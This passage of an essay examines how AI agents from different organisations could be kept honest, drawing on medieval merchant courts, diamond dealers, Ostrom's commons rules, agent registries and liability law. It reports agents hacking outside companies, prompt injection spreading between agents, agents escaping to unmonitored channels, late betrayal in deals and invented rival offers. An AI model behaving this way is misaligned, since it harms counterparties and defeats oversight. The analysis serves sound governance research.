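The September terms provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits. They set no limit on AI development and give neither side a right to inspect the other, so neither side gives up much by joining or can be caught cheating. That makes the agreement easy to keep, like the shallow treaties in Barrett's theory. It could still make a deeper agreement easier to reach if officials used the talks to agree on which data centres count as large or to test monitoring equipment together.

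The incident channel could be useful sooner, because it might prevent a false alarm from starting a conflict. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also hacked at least one other outside company. If one of their targets had been a Chinese bank, Beijing would have had to decide quickly whether the intrusion was an accident or an attack. An American official could explain over the channel that nobody had ordered it. But a government that had ordered an intrusion would say the same, so the official would also need evidence that China could check, such as the agents' logs.

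## Rules for AI agents that meet across organisations

Companies, unlike states, can sue over a broken deal, but a lawsuit is too slow and expensive for most of the small deals that AI agents could make with strangers in other countries. Medieval merchants had a similar problem, because a town's court could do little about a trader who had already left.

### A judge who only keeps records

*The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models merchants who never meet the same partner twice, so none of them fears losing a partner's future business. In a small community, gossip can still keep them honest, because everyone will refuse to deal with a known cheat. In a large community, merchants know too little about strangers for gossip to work. The model therefore includes a judge who hears complaints and keeps records but cannot seize anything.

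Before a trade, each merchant can pay the judge to look up whether the other has any unpaid judgments. Each then trades honestly or cheats. A merchant who paid for the lookup and was still cheated can pay to complain, and the judge, who always finds the truth, awards damages. If the cheat refuses to pay, the judge records the refusal, and from then on nobody will deal honestly with the cheat.

Suppose an honest trade earns each merchant 10, a lookup costs 5, and cheating an honest partner earns 30, which is 20 more than honesty. An honest merchant nets 5 from each future trade. If a gain one trade later is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now, all those future trades are worth 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 45. Merchants then do best by trading honestly if damages are between 20 and 45. If damages are below 20, a merchant earns more by cheating and paying them, and if they are above 45, a cheat would rather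 give up future trades than pay. The victim must also receive at least what it costs to complain, or nobody would report a cheat.

Merchants have a selfish reason to do the lookup, because the judge hears complaints only from those who did, and a partner will cheat anyone who skips it. When the system works, nobody cheats or complains, so the lookup is its only running cost. A corrupt judge could threaten to report honest merchants as cheats, but Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, since the judge's business depends on a reputation for honesty.

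The model was inspired by the fairs of Champagne, the centre of European trade in the thirteenth century. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, object that public courts enforced contracts there. By the 1260s, the count's fair-wardens could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Foreign merchants could also choose between the count's courts and the towns' courts, so both had a reason to judge impartially. The model still shows that records alone can support honest trade, but the fairs are poor evidence that this ever happened in practice.

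### Maghribi traders and diamond dealers

The economist Avner Greif made a similar argument about the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and relied on agents in distant ports. He argued that if an agent cheated one member of the group, the others would refuse to employ him. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reply that the Maghribis used formal courts and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition acting this way. Greif maintained in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that courts played only a marginal role. The two sides partly agree, since Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a network of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts.

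New York's diamond dealers are better evidence, because their system was still running when *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) described it. The 2,000 members of the Diamond Dealers Club could make a binding deal with a handshake and two words. Each had agreed to take disputes to the club's arbitrators, and the club fined or expelled members who went to court instead. It kept judgments secret as long as the loser paid promptly, much as the judge in the model records only unpaid ones. Some twenty diamond exchanges around the world enforced each other's judgments, so a cheat could not escape one by moving to Antwerp.

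The club also admitted visiting dealers if a member sponsored them. The sponsor accepted full financial responsibility for whatever the visitor did on the premises, and in return could collect 1 per cent of the visitor's deals.

Even this private order needed some help from the state, because courts had to turn away members who had agreed to arbitrate. It also relied on family ties. Richman (2006), in *How Community Institutions Create Economic Advantage*, argues that dealers stayed honest partly to protect what they would pass on to the next generation, so even a dealer close to retirement had something to lose. Richman later reports in *An Autopsy of Cooperation* that trust among the dealers has eroded, and with it their confidence in the arbitrators.

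### What a new name costs

These arrangements depended on lasting identities, shared records and the power to exclude. AI agents largely lack all three. They enter a market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to", as Anthropic puts it, and their owners can copy or repurpose them at will.

The merchants' system would fail if traders could change names cheaply. Suppose a merchant with a bad record could start again under a new name for 8. A cheat would then change names rather than pay damages above 8, so cheating would bring in an extra 20 and cost at most 8. Cheating would remain profitable unless a fresh start cost at least 20. Making newcomers prove themselves would raise that cost. If they earned nothing on their first six trades, for example, a fresh start would cost about 21. The diamond club similarly required a $5,000 entry fee and two years' probation. But honest newcomers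 bear this cost too. A refundable deposit of 20 would be cheaper for them, because they would lose only the interest, though someone would have to decide when a trader forfeits the deposit.

An agent that can use many names can also endorse itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute for the national government, cites an investigation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Investigators could find only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88 agents. If a rating system counts endorsements, one owner with 88 agents can supply 88 of them.

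Giving each agent a permanent name would only partly solve this, because its owner can change the underlying model or its instructions overnight. A good record is then weak evidence of how competent the new version is. But the owner still has a reputation to lose, so it makes more sense to attach the record to the owner and note which version of the agent earned it.

### Who is building the registries

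*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work technically. Each agent would have an identifier linked to cryptographic keys, which let others check that a message came from it. It would also carry signed credentials. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a seller's agent had completed 500 sales, and a buyer's agent could check the signature before dealing with it. The signature proves only who made the statement, so the buyer would still have to trust the marketplace to report sales accurately.

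To help settle disputes, Reid and colleagues propose that each company sign the log of its own agents' actions and that the logs use a common system of identities. A signature commits the company to one version of events, though it doesn't prove that an action took place. The companies would also agree in advance on arbitrators, standards of evidence and a period in which either side could cancel a large deal.

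Payment companies have made the most practical progress. Mastercard's Agent Pay, launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made a purchase on a cardholder's behalf. Visa and Stripe have similar services. Card networks are well suited to such rules because they already know their merchants, keep records, reverse disputed charges and can expel cheats. But they cover only payments, so they are little help when two agents share data or compete for computing time.

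Outside these networks, MIT's Project NANDA is assembling a registry that would combine reputation scores from many institutions. The technical standards for agent identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues the identities. Reid and colleagues compare this gap to the one that Let's Encrypt filled for websites by issuing free security certificates automatically. A company that sells agents has no incentive to vouch for agents it doesn't control. Credentials are also difficult to withdraw without a central body that everyone consults, so current systems make them expire quickly. This is awkward for agents that run for months.

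### Ostrom's conditions and the flooded queue

Groups that share a resource need more than a record of who cheated. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that communities had managed themselves, some of them for centuries. She found that the lasting ones tended to meet eight conditions:

- Clear boundaries show who may use the resource and where it ends.
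- The rules suit local conditions, and what users put in is in proportion to what they take out.
- Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
- Monitors who answer to the users, or are users themselves, watch behaviour and the state of the resource.
- Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
- Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
- Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise.
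- Larger systems divide these tasks among several levels.

In one run of Anthropic's job-queue experiment, the agents' programs sent 2.4 million requests and 117 jobs were accepted, which shows what can happen when users can't agree on rules or settle disputes. Each program asked for a place in the queue 30 times a second, so ten of them could send that many requests in a little over two hours.

A queue is easier to restore than a fishery, because it recovers as soon as the requests stop and its operator can count every request. So the operator could limit requests without waiting for the agents to agree, or charge for them. At one cent per request, that run would have cost the agents $24,000, or about $205 per accepted job, which would have given them a strong reason to ask less often. A limit on each agent is harder to enforce, because an owner who registers a hundred agents gets a hundred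 times the allowance. Of Ostrom's conditions, AI agents therefore make the first, knowing who the users are, the hardest to meet.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on good practice, but thinks its success would depend on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model collaborates. Reid and colleagues have less faith in voluntary restraint, because unrestrained agents will take whatever the others leave. They prefer quotas or prices built into the system, with automatic pauses when total use gets too high. They would keep the triggers secret so that agents couldn't exploit them. This conflicts with Ostrom's third condition, because users would struggle to help change a threshold they don't know.

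### When agents cross company boundaries

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings: one company controls every agent in a system, several companies share a system under agreed rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority. In each successive setting, a single company controls fewer of the possible remedies. The table lists some of the failures Reid and colleagues expect when companies share a system.

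| Failure | Example | Proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Two agents interpret "deadline" differently | Shared definitions, joint testing |
| Spreading attack | Hidden instructions in a web page pass from agent to agent | Filters, fewer permissions, labels that trace where data came from |
| Late betrayal | An agent builds trust in small deals, then cheats on a large one | Human approval, binding contracts, reputation records |
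| Escape from the shared system | A customer's agent persuades another to move to an outside channel | A list of permitted services |
| Stampede | Buyers' agents all switch to the cheapest supplier, whose price then jumps | Delays, automatic pauses |

Some of these dangers are already real. One assessment of Moltbook found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. The evidence for others, such as bad-faith bargaining, comes mainly from simulations. The study offers a framework for thinking about risks, so it gives little idea of how often each failure would occur or how well the controls would work together. Some controls could also cause new problems. For instance, rephrasing incoming messages can break up hidden instructions but might change the terms of an offer.

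The problems that Reid and colleagues leave open mostly concern the third setting. If a failure spreads across several platforms, no single operator can stop it, and an operator that tried might be liable for the interruption. No platform sits between all the agents, so nobody is in a position to notice when a few of them gain control of a shared registry. Agents may also drift towards shorthand that people can't read, which would make even a complete log useless as evidence. Reid and colleagues advise companies to treat every unfamiliar agent on the open internet as a possible enemy. This is sensible for each company, but it means turning down honest strangers, the loss that the merchants' judge was supposed to prevent.

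### Markets designed for agents

Tomašev and colleagues go further and propose designing the market itself. They would partly separate agents' markets from the ordinary economy, perhaps with a special currency, so that a crash among fast-trading agents would do less damage outside. They recognise that no single company or government controls how separate the markets are. Keeping them separate is a cooperation problem, because each company could gain by connecting its own agents more directly.

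They also suggest giving every user the same budget of this currency, an idea they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and want the same hotel room, which is worth 60 credits to Ana and 40 to Ben. Ana's agent wins the room for 41. The room and her remaining 59 credits are together worth 119 to her, so she would not swap with Ben. To Ben, her position is worth 40 + 59 = 99, so he prefers to keep his 100. The outcome passes Dworkin's "envy test", because neither would rather have what the other has.

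Equal budgets don't make up for differences in the agents' abilities. If Ben's agent misjudged what he wanted and paid 70 for the room, he would end up with 70 credits' worth and envy Ana. Rich users could also regain their advantage by buying credits, unless someone controlled the exchange. Giving each user a budget also rewards people who create fake users. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ways to prove that an account belongs to a unique person, such as iris scans or vouching by people already verified, but these don't help when the users are companies, which can create subsidiaries.

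The same currency could reward agents for work on public goals such as reducing pollution, in what Tomašev and colleagues call a mission economy. This would work only if agents couldn't meet the measure of success without doing the work. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that earlier mission programmes, run by people, have often disappointed and that critics accuse such programmes of simplifying problems and picking winners.

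### What an agent owes the other side

The rules for lawyers who negotiate for clients are a useful precedent for AI agents. Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's model rules forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. The official commentary allows conventional bluffs, such as claims about what something is worth or what settlement a client would accept. Under such a rule, an AI agent whose principal would pay 60 could say that 48 was too much, but it could not invent a rival offer at 45. It would have no general duty to volunteer facts that helped the other side.

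A similar rule for AI agents would be easiest to enforce for claims that an outsider can check, such as the existence of a rival offer. It should also cover prompt injection, which goes well beyond bluffing because it hijacks the other side's agent. A stricter rule could also forbid bluffs about price and let agents stay silent instead. Such an agent would have to refuse every question about its limit, because if it answered only when the truth was convenient, the other side could infer the limit from its silence.

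A lawyer who lies for a client risks losing a licence that is worth more than any one case. An AI agent has no licence to lose, so the duty to be honest has to fall on the company that deploys it or the developer that trained it. The deploying company is much like the diamond dealer who sponsored a visitor, since it profits from the agent's deals and can choose how much freedom the agent has.

Courts have begun to hold organisations responsible for what their AI agents do. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In most American states, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person has reviewed the terms.

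Reid and colleagues give the example of a buyer that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The seller could not have known that the limit had changed, whereas the buyer could have made its agent check again, so it seems fair to hold the buyer to the deal. If a fault in the model had caused the mistake, the buyer might try to recover its loss from the developer, but their contract could limit such claims.

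Intent is harder for courts to assess. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal considered cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price after a technical fault. Most of the judges decided whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake by looking at what its programmer knew when writing the program. They found no such knowledge and held the exchange liable for cancelling the trades. This approach suits software that follows fixed rules. If a language model invents a rival offer that nobody planned, the programmer may have had no guilty knowledge, and a court would do better to ask whether the company took reasonable care, as the tribunal did with Air Canada.

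Some harms have no obvious defendant. When a thousand buyers' agents cause harm by rushing to act at once, each may have acted reasonably. An agent may also keep running after its owner has disappeared or gone bankrupt, and victims can't collect a judgment against such an owner unless someone has already set the money aside. Marketplaces could therefore require a deposit or insurance at least as large as the biggest deal an agent is allowed to make.
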